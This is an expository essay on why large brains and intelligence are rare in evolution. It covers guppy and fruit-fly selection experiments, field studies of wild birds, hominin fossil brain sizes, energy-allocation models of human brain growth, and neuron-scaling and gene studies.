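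The best comparative support comes from a study of 186 primate species by Street and colleagues. Brain size, social learning and lifespan were linked even after the researchers controlled for how much mothers invest in their young, so the link is not just a by-product of slow growth in large-brained species. Street and colleagues think that large brains, social life and long lives first made primates rely more on culture, and that this reliance then favoured still larger brains in some lineages. In *The cultural brain hypothesis* (2017), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues also treat culture as a cause of brain expansion.

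This feedback might explain why a few lineages evolved much larger brains than the rest. It also makes the hypothesis difficult to test, because each trait is both a cause and an effect of the others. But copying could also reduce the need for intelligence, since an animal that can imitate a good solution gains less from being able to work one out. Which effect is stronger may depend on how hard the skill is to copy.

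### How common are the niches where a larger brain pays?

Each of these benefits depends on how an animal lives. Remembering fruit trees is useless to an animal that eats grass. American Scientist describes a deep-sea fish, the bony-eared assfish, whose body is 60 times larger than a baby trout's but whose brain is about the same size. It needs only a few simple behaviours to hover in dark water and eat small prey such as snails.

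That fits the payoff explanation only if there are few niches in which a larger brain increases fitness on balance. If there are many such niches and few lineages have evolved the brains to use them, difficulty of design better explains why intelligence is rare.

None of these comparisons counts the niches. One reason is that researchers describe a niche by looking at the animal that already lives in it, so their analyses can't include opportunities that no animal has taken. Suppose a grazing animal could do much better by digging up buried tubers in the dry season, but no grazer has ever been clever enough to find them. Its way of life would appear to require little intelligence, and researchers would enter the animal in a regression as a small-brained species in an undemanding niche.

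Some of the evidence suggests that such niches are fairly common, at least for modestly larger brains. The released animals did better with larger brains in places where they had not evolved, and this held across several classes of vertebrates. The most ambitious version of the payoff view holds that intelligence is useful nearly everywhere, but that a dependable and accessible supply of energy to support it is uncommon.

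Van Schaik and colleagues argue for this version by comparing social carnivores with monkeys and apes. The two groups face similar mental demands but differ greatly in brain size, which the researchers take to mean that the burden of a large brain holds some lineages back. But carnivores might also have smaller brains because the variants needed for larger ones seldom arose. Comparing species shows which brains evolved, but not how often such variants arose.

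Studies within a species come closer to measuring the fitness payoff because they can compare the survival and breeding of individuals with larger and smaller brains. *Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness* made this comparison in free-ranging primates and found no relation between brain size and fitness.

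## Selection experiments and fitness in wild animals

Comparisons between species can't settle whether a larger brain caused an animal's success or only accompanied it. Breeders can test for causation by choosing which animals reproduce. If lines bred for larger brains or faster learning repeatedly have fewer young, the genes that improved those traits probably also reduced the number of young. Field biologists can't control breeding, but they can test wild animals' intelligence and record which ones survive and reproduce.

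### Breeding guppies for brain size

The best-known selection experiment on brain size began in 2011 with guppies, small freshwater fish from Trinidad. Researchers have to kill a guppy to weigh its brain, so the team let each pair breed first and then selected offspring based on their parents' brains. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team started three separate populations of 75 pairs and scored each pair by how far both parents' brains were above or below the size expected for their body length. In each population, offspring of the top 20 percent of pairs founded a large-brained line and offspring of the bottom 20 percent founded a small-brained line, making six lines in all. The team then repeated the selection within each line.

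The speed of the response depends on heritability, roughly the share of the differences between animals that parents pass on through their genes. Breeders use the formula

response = heritability × selection differential

where the selection differential is the gap between the chosen parents and the population average. Kotrschal and colleagues put the heritability of relative brain size in guppies at about 0.63. If the chosen parents have brains 10 percent above average, their young should have brains about 6.3 percent above average.

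After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained guppy lines differed in relative brain size by 9.0 percent in females and 7.7 percent in males, according to *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) report in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* that by the fifth generation the gap was 15.4 percent and the number of neurons differed by 11.9 percent. The researchers selected the two lines in opposite directions, so some of the gap may come from brains that shrank, which wouldn't show that larger brains are easy to evolve.

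The first learning test took place after two generations. Researchers placed a card with two symbols at one side of a female's tank and a card with four at the other, with food beside only one of them. They later removed the food and recorded which card she swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often. The biologists Healy and Rowe objected that these fish may have been hungrier or may have relied more on sight. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that every fish had eaten each day, and that a separate feeding test found no significant difference in appetite, though its sample of 24 females was too small to rule out a modest one. A later experiment avoided the problem of hunger by using a mate as the reward. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues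 (2014) found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster, though eagerness to mate might explain this.

Selection for larger brains made guppies learn faster but did not give them a better strategy for learning. Boussard and colleagues trained 96 females to push aside a disc of one colour to get food, then switched the rewarded colour ten times. Some species adapt faster with each switch, as if they had learned that when one colour stops working, the other will work. Neither group of guppies did so, and both made more errors as the switches went on. But after each switch, the large-brained females learned the new colour somewhat faster. They also made more errors on the first trial after a switch, which Boussard and colleagues interpret as a sign of better memory, because a fish that does not yet know about the switch should pick the colour that worked before.

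### What the larger brain gained and lost

The large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and they aged faster. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) found that large-brained guppies kept in comfortable conditions lived 22 percent shorter lives than small-brained ones, with a similar effect in both sexes.

To test whether a larger brain helps against predators, Kotrschal and colleagues put 800 tagged adult guppies in each of six artificial streams, half large-brained and half small-brained. In the seventh week they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies. Thirteen weeks later, an estimated 50.2 percent of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6 percent of the small-brained ones. Among males the figures were 38.3 and 40.0 percent, too close to count as a difference. Large-brained males are more colourful,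 so predators may have spotted them more easily. Faster ageing would have lowered the large-brained females' survival, so it can't explain their advantage.

The females' survival was about 15 percent higher in relative terms. If a female's fitness were her chance of survival multiplied by her number of young, having about 13 percent fewer young would cancel this gain. The stream experiment did not measure both survival and number of young. The fish also had almost as much food as they could eat, so the energy needs of a larger brain probably mattered less than they would in a lean season. On the other hand, the shorter lifespan may matter little in rivers where predators eat most guppies before they grow old. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, call the wider evidence on predators and brain evolution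 inconclusive, and suggest that predators may affect young and adult fish differently.

A newer experiment selected for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals selected for larger telencephalon size* reports that the lines differed by about 10 percent in telencephalon volume after five generations. In the third generation, males with larger telencephalons did better on a self-control test. *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* found no such difference between the lines among females of that generation, but their telencephalons had not yet diverged in size. Researchers have not yet reported the losses in gut size and offspring that came with selection on the whole brain. If those losses are absent, enlarging one useful region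 may improve performance with fewer losses than enlarging the whole brain.

The guppy evidence is weaker because the same small group of researchers carried out most of the studies, on fish descended from one laboratory stock. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Leslie Aiello, who co-proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted similar work on mice. Boussard and colleagues mention that mice from large-brained lines have also done better at reversal learning, but this supports only the benefit of larger brains, not the losses.

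### Fruit flies that learn faster

Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, asks whether better learning seldom evolves because the genetic variants for it are missing or because its costs exceed its benefits. To find out, he and Frederic Mery had selected fruit flies for better learning over 51 generations, as described in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (Mery and Kawecki 2002). In each generation, the flies spent three hours with two places to lay eggs, one flavoured with orange and the other with pineapple. One also contained quinine, which tastes bitter but has no smell. They then offered the flies both flavours without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They alternated which flavour was bitter between generations, so an inborn preference for orange or pineapple did not help.

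The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but within about two dozen generations all the selected populations did. Unselected flies could reach similar scores with enough training, so selection had made the flies learn faster rather than given them an ability they lacked. The selected flies also remembered for longer. After three hours they still avoided the fruit that had been bitter, while unselected flies had lost most of their preference after one.

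The flies selected with fruit also learned better than unselected flies to avoid a smell that the researchers had paired with violent shaking. Kawecki concludes that evolution had acted on a fairly general ability to learn what to avoid. Another experiment selected flies directly for avoiding a smell paired with shaking, but this produced no improvement. Selection can probably still improve performance on this task, since the flies selected with fruit had improved at much the same one.

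Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, showed that flies selected for faster learning competed less well as larvae when food was short. They put eggs from each population in a vial with eggs from a white-eyed strain and so little food that fewer than half the larvae could survive. Unselected flies made up about 80 percent of the survivors in their vials, but selected flies made up only about 55 percent in theirs. Even if crowding this severe is unusual in nature, the loss is thousands of times larger than the disadvantage of one part in 10,000 that can keep a variant from spreading. With plenty of food, the selected flies survived to adulthood and bred early in life as well as the others did. Inbreeding does not explain their disadvantage when food was short, because crosses between the selected populations did not remove it.

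Selection also shortened females' lives by 15 percent and males' by 10 percent. Conversely, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40 percent worse when young. Flies that evolved to grow well on very poor food also became worse learners. These trade-offs would be unlikely to appear in both directions by chance, so some of the same genes probably affect learning, growth and ageing. Kawecki thinks the weaker larvae matter much more than the shorter lives, since wild flies rarely live long enough to show signs of ageing. However, two experiments showed no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasitoids, insects whose young develop inside a host and kill it.

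### Why the losses vary

Dornhaus distinguishes constitutive costs, which an animal incurs whether or not it uses an ability, from induced costs, which it incurs only when using it. The larvae's weakness is constitutive, because it appears before the flies have to choose where to lay eggs. Learning also takes time that an animal could spend feeding, and a learner makes mistakes that an animal with the right inborn behaviour avoids. Some cactus bees feed from a single species of cactus and can recognise its flowers from birth. A young bumblebee can learn to use many kinds of flower, but it may first spend a long time learning what a flower is.

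The evidence from other insects is mixed. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) reports that better learning came with lower fertility in cabbage white butterflies and with shorter lives in bumblebees. The bumblebee researchers concluded that better cognition does not necessarily improve foraging for either the individual or the colony. However, Kawecki cites earlier work on bumblebees as one of the few demonstrations that learning is beneficial in natural surroundings. Both results could be right if fast learners collect more food per day but work for fewer days.

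*What are the costs of learning?* looked for similar losses in parasitoid wasps selected for fast learning and found none in lifespan, fat reserves, body size or number of eggs. But the wasps' learning gradually returned to its old level when selection stopped, and declined less when selection was only weakened, which the study interprets as a sign of a small constitutive cost. The wasps lived in comfortable conditions, though, and in fruit flies the most serious loss appeared only when food was short. Experiments that meet all of an animal's needs may therefore easily miss losses that affect fitness in the wild.

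Selection for learning may so often bring losses because a breeder can draw only on the genetic differences that remain in a population. If a variant improved learning without any drawback, natural selection would probably have spread it through the population already. The remaining differences probably include many variants whose benefits and drawbacks are nearly balanced. Mery and Kawecki make a related argument, suggesting that learning must reduce fitness in other ways because many animal populations still vary so much in learning ability.

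The experiments therefore measure the disadvantages of the variants that populations happen to have, not the smallest possible disadvantage of better learning. Variants that improve learning without weakening larvae might be possible but arise very rarely, in which case the low payoff would itself result partly from difficulty of design. For the next small improvement, the losses in guppies and flies are good evidence for the payoff explanation, but they don't explain why no less harmful improvement was available.

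### How much a quick response proves

One attempt at selection with flies failed, but the other guppy and fly lines responded within a few generations or a few dozen. Selection should have achieved little if variants for slightly larger brains or slightly faster learning were scarce. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* infers from the rapid, parallel response in guppies that the variants were already present in the population. By 1940, the psychologist Robert Tryon had similarly bred one line of rats that was good at learning a maze and another that was bad at it. Difficulty of design therefore does not seem to limit brains and learning over this range.

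A response to selection that draws on existing variants can't show how long new ones would take to appear. In female guppies the gap between the lines grew by 9 percentage points in the first two generations, and the overall gap reached 15.4 percent three generations later. The response may have been slowing, but the figures come from different samples and are too few to establish a trend. A 15 percent gap is tiny compared with the threefold difference in size between human and great ape brains. The flies' improvement was also modest. Their brains have about 100,000 neurons, and they became quicker at linking a smell with a bad experience, which they could already do.

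Learning might also help a population reach designs that natural selection would otherwise miss. Kawecki describes a mathematical model in which the ability to learn lets a population cross a fitness valley. This could happen if learning made up for some of the harm from an unhelpful combination of genes. Mery and Kawecki also partly tested the idea in flies by measuring how learning affects the evolution of inborn preferences. They bred some populations only from eggs laid on pineapple. Populations whose flies first had a chance to learn that orange was bitter evolved a stronger inborn preference for pineapple than populations without that chance. When the researchers selected for orange instead, the chance to learn slowed the evolution of the inborn preference.

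Kawecki suggests that the effect of learning depended on the flies' initial preferences. The flies already preferred orange slightly, laying about 57 percent of their eggs on it in one measurement. Learning could then lead flies with weak and strong inborn preferences to make much the same choice, leaving less genetic difference for selection to act on. With pineapple, which the flies tended to avoid at first, learning may have most helped those with the weakest aversion and so strengthened selection on genetic differences. The experiment involved no fitness valley, and it gives no reason to assume that learning usually speeds up evolution.

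### Testing wild animals and following them

Laboratory animals rarely have to find food in winter or defend a territory, so field researchers test wild animals and then record how long they live or how many young they raise. In a 2018 study, Ashton and colleagues tested wild Australian magpies on self-control, learning which colour hid food, relearning after the colours were switched, and spatial memory. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and females with higher scores did better on three measures of breeding success. But birds from larger groups also scored higher, a difference that emerged early in life. Growing up in a large group may have improved their learning. The breeding advantage may therefore not have favoured any particular genes, and it leads to evolution only if offspring inherit some of what produced the advantage.

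Memory tests on mountain chickadees are closer to a problem the birds face in the wild, because they hide food and have to find it again in winter. In the mountains of California, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2019) set up feeders that read each bird's electronic leg tag and opened only for the birds assigned to them. Young birds that made fewer mistakes in finding their feeder were more likely to survive their first winter. This is one of the clearest cases of a mental ability improving survival in the wild, but the ability is memory for places, which these birds depend on unusually heavily.

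Cole and colleagues (2012) briefly brought 468 wild great tits into captivity, gave them a problem to solve for food, and followed their breeding after release. Females that solved it laid more eggs, apparently because they were better at finding food near the nest. They also abandoned their nests more often, which left little or no overall selection for problem-solving. The researchers' nest visits may have caused some of these desertions, so solvers might have done better if left undisturbed.

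Psychologists at the University of Exeter tested how quickly pheasant chicks could reverse an association they had learned. According to Nautilus, the chicks that reversed it faster were less likely to survive. The researchers' favoured explanation is that the birds lived on managed land, where food was plentiful and easy to find. A bird that kept returning to the same feeder ate well and covered little ground, while a more flexible bird met more predators as it tried other places. If so, the disadvantage came from how the birds used their ability rather than from the energy needs of their brains, and it might disappear where food supplies change often.

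Some shrews, moles and stoats lose as much as a quarter of their brain size in autumn and regain it in spring, according to Nautilus. In winter they perform worse on mental tasks but need less energy. Because these changes happen within the same animal, differences between species or family lines can't explain the pattern. The regrowth suggests that the larger brain is worth having once food returns.

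Field studies like these can detect strong selection but not the weak selection that may matter over thousands of generations. Suppose researchers follow 468 birds, half of which solve a problem, and about half of all the birds survive the year. Survival in the two groups would often differ by 4 or 5 percentage points by chance, so a real disadvantage of 1 percent would be very hard to detect. When researchers find no overall effect of intelligence on fitness, as they did in great tits, there could still be weak but steady selection for or against it.

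## Models and fossils of human brain growth

Over millions of years, even weak selection can change brains enough to show in fossils. Brains changed most in our own lineage, the hominins, which are the species more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees. On the hominin branch that led to us, brain size roughly tripled over the past four million years.

### The fossil record

Brains don't fossilise, so researchers measure the space inside the skull. A cubic centimetre of brain weighs about a gram, so volumes and weights are roughly interchangeable. The two australopith figures below come from Jerison, Early and colleagues (2025), in *Digitized endocasts and brains*, and most of the others from González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*

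| Hominins | Approximate age | Brain size in cubic centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Australopiths | From 4 million years ago | 440 and 530 in two specimens |
| *Homo habilis* | 1.8 million years ago | 500 to 800 |
| Asian *Homo erectus* | From 1.5 million years ago | About 1,000 |
| Early Neanderthals in Spain | 400,000 years ago | 1,241 on average |
| Later Neanderthals | Under 100,000 years ago | 1,600 to 1,700 in several large skulls |
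| Living women | Today | 1,200 to 1,300 |

Our own species had larger brains in the last ice age than it has now. They shrank within the past 10,000 years or so.

In *Brain-body allometry revisited across mammals*, Hawks writes that scientists used to assume a simple, gradual increase in human brain size, but that finds from the past two decades have revealed much more variation. Brains could have grown steadily within each species, or new species could have appeared with larger brains that then stayed the same size. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel and colleagues (2024) tested these possibilities statistically and found that growth within species accounted for the overall increase in relative brain size. This growth was faster in more recent lineages. The remaining differences between species correlated with body size, not time.

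If brains grew gradually within species, there was probably no deep fitness valley between an australopith's brain size and ours, because populations lived at the sizes in between. The finding of gradual growth depends on how researchers sort a modest number of skulls into species, since two species mistaken for one can look like a single species whose brain grew. Researchers can also learn little from skulls about how the brains were wired.

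### How fast was it?

*Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* estimates that human brain size evolved at 23 times the mammalian background rate. The method stretches each branch of the family tree until random drift at the background rate would explain the change along it. Under random drift, the typical distance a trait moves rises only with the square root of the branch's length, so stretching a branch 23-fold implies a change about 4.8 times as large as expected. The estimate therefore does not mean that human brains grew 23 times as fast as other brains. The rate was 21 times the background on the branch leading to one African mouse and 16 times on the branch leading to the living elephants.

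Other analyses disagree about how exceptional humans are. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* (Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared 140 placental mammals and found that absolute adult brain size increased fastest on the elephant branch, with humans high but not first. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* describes earlier work by Montgomery and colleagues (2010), who found that the absolute change in humans was exceptional but the rate relative to body size was not. Human brain size increased quickly for a mammal by most measures, but whether it increased fastest depends on the measure and the method. We also pay attention to the human branch because its brain became so large, so an unusually high rate is less surprising than it would be on a branch chosen at random.

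### What made a large brain worth its energy?

Fossils can't tell us why brains grew. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, approached the question with a model that predicts brain and body size in kilograms. It follows a female from birth and divides her body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Her genes determine how she splits the energy that remains after upkeep:

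growth of a tissue = (its share of spare energy × spare energy) ÷ energy needed to build one kilogram of it

In the model, a kilogram of brain needs about ten times as much energy for upkeep as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. The brain learns and stores skills for getting food, and an adult's skill is proportional to her brain mass. Skill and body size together determine how much energy she takes in. González-Forero and Gardner searched for the growth schedule that leaves the most offspring when everyone else follows it too, so that no mutant could beat it.

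A female gets food by meeting four kinds of challenge. She can forage alone, forage with a partner, compete against another individual, or join a partner in competing against another pair. When she forages alone, her chance of success is

c / (c + d)

where c rises with her skill and d is the difficulty. With the settings that produce a human-sized brain, an adult succeeds about 91 percent of the time, and a female with half her skill about 74 percent. In competition, d is the ability of the rivals, so it rises as everyone's brain grows and extra skill gains less.

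The mix that best matched modern women was 60 percent foraging alone, 30 percent foraging with a partner, 10 percent competition between groups and no competition between individuals. It gave an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the observed 1.31. Other mixes closely matched the adult brain and body sizes of five extinct species of *Homo*.

These percentages do not measure how much each challenge contributed to our large brains. In the model, individuals who always forage alone evolve brains of Neanderthal size, which is larger than ours. Cooperation makes brains smaller because individuals can rely on a partner's skill, so adding the social challenges brings the predicted brain down to human size. Brain size also depends on how quickly the returns from learning diminish. If extra skill soon stops bringing in much more food, even individuals who always forage alone evolve brains no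 larger than those of late *Homo erectus*. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept the returns high, because a skilled person could go on learning from others.

McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, welcomed the method but pointed out that the model leaves out culture, so culture's role here is speculative. He added that some results are sensitive to details, such as how skill turns into reproductive success, and that the model has no clear implications for other species. The models of Muthukrishna and colleagues do include culture.

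The close match to adult sizes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four percentages must add up to 100, which leaves three free numbers to fit two measurements, brain mass and body mass, for each species. González-Forero and Gardner also chose the values of nine poorly known quantities so that the model reproduced human growth when females faced only ecological challenges. This may have favoured the ecological explanation before they added any social challenges. The model also ignores ways social intelligence could increase fitness without bringing in food, such as by helping to win mates or protect infants.

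The model provides little evidence about difficulty of design, because it assumes that every extra gram of brain adds useful skill and that mutations can produce any growth schedule. Given those assumptions, a human-sized brain has a net fitness benefit only under particular conditions, including hard foraging and slowly diminishing returns from learning. This supports the low-payoff explanation, since few animals may ever have met those conditions together.

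### Was the large brain a by-product?

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used the same model but followed evolution step by step rather than calculating only its endpoint. González-Forero started with females of australopith size, then changed the challenges they faced and the returns from learning. Adult brain mass evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, and body mass from about 30 to 50 kilograms.

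In this version, survival is constant and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and on nothing else. The brain evolves because the same mutations affect both traits:

change in brain size = supply of mutations × sum over all ages of (genetic link between brain size and follicle number × selection on follicle number)

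If brain size and follicle count are not linked at any age, the brain doesn't evolve. The link arises during development. A girl who puts more energy into her brain has fewer follicles when young, but she learns more and later takes in enough energy to support more of them. Hard foraging and slowly diminishing returns from learning strengthen this later link, and the brain evolves to be larger.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles conclude that the human brain is a "spandrel" in the model, a by-product of selection for something else. If they are right, there is no need for the usual assumption that selection favoured large brains for themselves. However, the result follows from the decision to let only follicles affect fitness, and they concede that it is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". By the same standard, a giraffe's long neck would be a by-product if its only benefit were to supply energy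 for calves. Fitness payoff includes such indirect effects, and in the model a larger brain usually increases fitness on balance in the early stages. At modern human size the effect becomes slightly negative, so the brain ends up a little larger than is best for fitness. The model therefore changes the explanation of how a large brain increased fitness, but it doesn't imply that the brain grew without any fitness benefit.

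The 2024 results are more informative about difficulty. González-Forero generated a million random sets of growth genes under the conditions that produce a human-sized brain. About 96 percent produced tiny bodies made entirely of brain tissue, and none of the rest reached hominin brain and body size. Selection could reach those sizes from an australopith-like ancestor, but from some small-bodied ancestors the brain disappeared. With foraging alone, a small-bodied ancestor did evolve a large brain. In this model, then, the same environment can lead to a large brain or none, depending on where a lineage starts. A lineage that never evolved a large brain may have had a poor starting point.

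The model is unrealistic in several ways. Its females reproduce without males, newborn brain size can't evolve, and one example calculation implies a population of 2.8 billion. González-Forero writes that his approach illustrates why the human brain could have evolved but has not established why it did.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles found a mixed match between the model and fossils. In the model, brains took about 250 steps to grow to modern human size. If a mutation takes 11,500 years to spread, this is about 2.9 million years, close to the age of the genus *Homo*, but they had not calibrated the length of a step with data. The model also produced a recent decrease in brain size, but the decrease was too small and began about 170,000 years too early. Simulated Neanderthal brains reached full size much too soon, and simulated brains on the way to *Homo habilis* swung unrealistically between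 400 and almost 1,000 grams.

Stone tools offer better support for the model. It needs slowly diminishing returns from learning only for *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and modern humans, and the tools, which were not used to fit it, suggest that knowledge began to accumulate across generations at about the time of *heidelbergensis*. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also cite evidence that many genes active in the brain are active in reproductive organs. This is weak support, because shared genes needn't produce the particular link through energy that the model depends on.

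### Brains that stayed small or shrank

If large brains evolve only where they increase fitness, some hominins should have kept small ones. Barras (2024) reports that small-brained species survived long after large-brained ones appeared, which led the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva to ask why selection would favour large brains at all. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of roughly 460 to 610 cubic centimetres, when other African hominins had brains at least twice as large. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 60,000 years ago with a brain of about 420 cubic centimetres.

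Species with different diets or habits can live side by side, so their survival doesn't mean that a larger brain brought no benefit to other hominins. But *naledi* is hard to explain if intelligence raises fitness nearly everywhere. It walked upright, had capable hands and belonged to our own genus, so it had many of the traits often thought to have made a large brain useful. Either a larger brain still wouldn't have raised its fitness, given its way of life, or the species lacked some later change that made brain growth possible in our lineage. We can't tell which from the fossils.

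The evidence from *floresiensis* depends on its ancestor, which researchers dispute. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, its body shrank from about 55 to 30 kilograms. If brain size changes with body size to the power of 0.54, the slope González-Forero found in his simulated bodies and similar to that in other primates, a brain of 980 grams would shrink to about 700. The actual brain was about 40 percent smaller than that, so selection probably favoured a smaller brain independently of body size. If the ancestor was closer to *Homo habilis*, with a brain of about 600 grams and a body similar in size to that of *floresiensis*, the brain shrank much less.

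The first possibility has parallels in the island dwarf hippos and cave goats, whose brains also shrank. Smaller brains have also evolved in parallel in two families of rodents at high elevation. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* (Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues, 2023) attributes this partly to competition for energy between organs. Repeated shrinkage under hard conditions fits the low-payoff explanation, but it is weak evidence against the explanation that intelligence is difficult to design.

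### What the speed of growth can show

Four million years is about 174,000 human generations of 23 years. Tripling the size of a brain takes about 100 increases of 1.1 percent each. If these happened one after another, the average wait was at most about 1,740 generations, or 40,000 years. In a population of 10,000, the formula for the rate of fixation gives that wait if each useful variant has a 1 percent advantage and new ones arise at a rate of about 1.4 in a million. That rate is easy to reach for a trait that many genes affect. If useful variants had arisen at a rate of only one in a trillion, our ancestors' brains would hardly have changed.

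This growth was very slow compared with what selective breeding can achieve. Guppies bred for large and small brains differed in brain size by 9 percent after two generations, while a 9 percent increase at the average fossil rate takes nearly 14,000 generations. Most of the time, a slightly larger brain must have had little or no net advantage. So once our lineage's brains had begun to grow, low payoff probably limited growth more than a shortage of variants for size did. But the fossil rate is an average, and the record doesn't rule out a wait of several hundred thousand years for one unusual change.

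We also can't infer from the speed of brain growth how long it took to begin. A single rare change could have made all the later increases useful and easy. The growth appears to have needed few new biological mechanisms. Gómez-Robles and colleagues found that, on the human branch, newborn brain size changed at close to the rate expected by chance, and that the unusual growth came after birth. Prolonging an existing process is probably easier to evolve than a new kind of brain.

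Such a change may have come long before the hominins. *Co-evolutionary dynamics* found a trend towards larger relative brain size in only three orders of mammals. The trend was strongest in primates, where it has lasted more than 55 million years. Brain mass increased on over 80 percent of primate branches, and body mass on fewer than 65 percent. The paper suggests that primates either escaped some limit on brain growth or adopted a way of life in which better brains and more demanding behaviour reinforced each other.

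A rare enabling change would count as difficulty of design if it was a new gene or a new arrangement of neurons, but not if it was shared care or a richer diet.

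## How hard a bigger brain is to build

Neuroscientists can count the neurons in different animals' brains, and geneticists can put human genes into other animals and see how their brains develop. This work can show more directly than fossils whether a larger brain requires a new design.

### How neuron numbers rise with brain size

Rodent species with more neurons also have larger neurons on average, so brain mass rises much faster than neuron number. In primates, the average neuron stays about the same size. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes both patterns with a power law:

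brain mass = c × (number of neurons)^e

Within each group, brain mass is proportional to the number of neurons raised to a power, which is 1.55 for rodents and 1.056 for primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore require a brain 35 times as heavy in rodents but only 11 times as heavy in primates. The capybara, a rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain, while a capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in 52 grams.

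The rule relating brain size to neuron number in primates predicts 93 billion neurons for a 1.5-kilogram brain, and men have 86 billion on average. A rodent would need a 35-kilogram brain to hold that many. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, with about as many neurons as its size implies. The rule fits the cortex less well, predicting 25 billion neurons where humans have 16 billion. This shortfall doesn't undermine her main point, because humans would have needed a new design only if they had more neurons than the rule predicts.

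| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | About 400 g | About 27 billion (estimate) | 5 to 7 billion (estimate) |
| Crow | About 10 g | About 1.6 billion (estimate) | About half the total, in the pallium |

The chimpanzee estimate comes from applying the primate rule to a 400-gram brain and assuming that the cortex holds 19 to 27 percent of the neurons. It is consistent with *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, which reports that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans. The crow estimate is twice the number for a 10-gram primate brain, because songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. *Parrots have evolved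 a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that songbirds have about as many neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex, as in the cerebellum.

The elephant figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), which counted the neurons in one adult male's brain. The cerebellum held 97.5 percent of them, perhaps because it processes signals from the trunk and very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as ours but has a third as many neurons. Those neurons are 10 to 40 times as large as the ones in other mammals' cortex.

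A large cortex with tightly packed neurons may have been hard to evolve. Of the three groups that Herculano-Houzel compared, only primates have one. In the other two, including insectivores such as moles, the cortex grows much faster than its number of neurons. Apes inherited this design from earlier primates, so it didn't have to evolve again when our ancestors' brains tripled in size.

### Genes that enlarge the cortex

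An embryo builds its cortex from progenitor cells, which can divide to make more progenitors or produce neurons. The more the progenitors multiply before producing neurons, the more neurons the cortex can have. Two of the genes known to affect this stage, ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, seem to work only in humans among living species.

ARHGAP11B appeared about five million years ago, when a copying error duplicated part of an older gene, according to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*. *The Gliocentric Brain* reports that the copy began to boost progenitors only after one DNA letter changed from C to G. Neanderthals and Denisovans, both extinct large-brained hominins, also had the gene.

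Researchers have tested the gene in organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* found that adding it to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors, the type most important for expanding the cortex. Interfering with it in human organoids reduced their number to the chimpanzee level.

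Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*, put the human gene ARHGAP11B into marmosets. In earlier experiments, mouse and ferret embryos were made to produce unusually large amounts of the gene's protein. The marmosets carried the gene with its own human control sequence, so the amount of protein was closer to natural. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that the marmoset fetuses developed a larger cortex with more neurons in its upper layers. The cortex was also folded, while a normal marmoset's is still smooth at that age.

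The experiment couldn't show whether a larger cortex makes a marmoset more intelligent, because the team studied only fetuses. Wieland Huttner, who led the work, said in Medical Xpress' *Human brain size gene triggers bigger brain in monkeys* (2020) that the team could not foresee how the gene would affect brain function after birth, so they considered it ethically necessary to study fetuses first.

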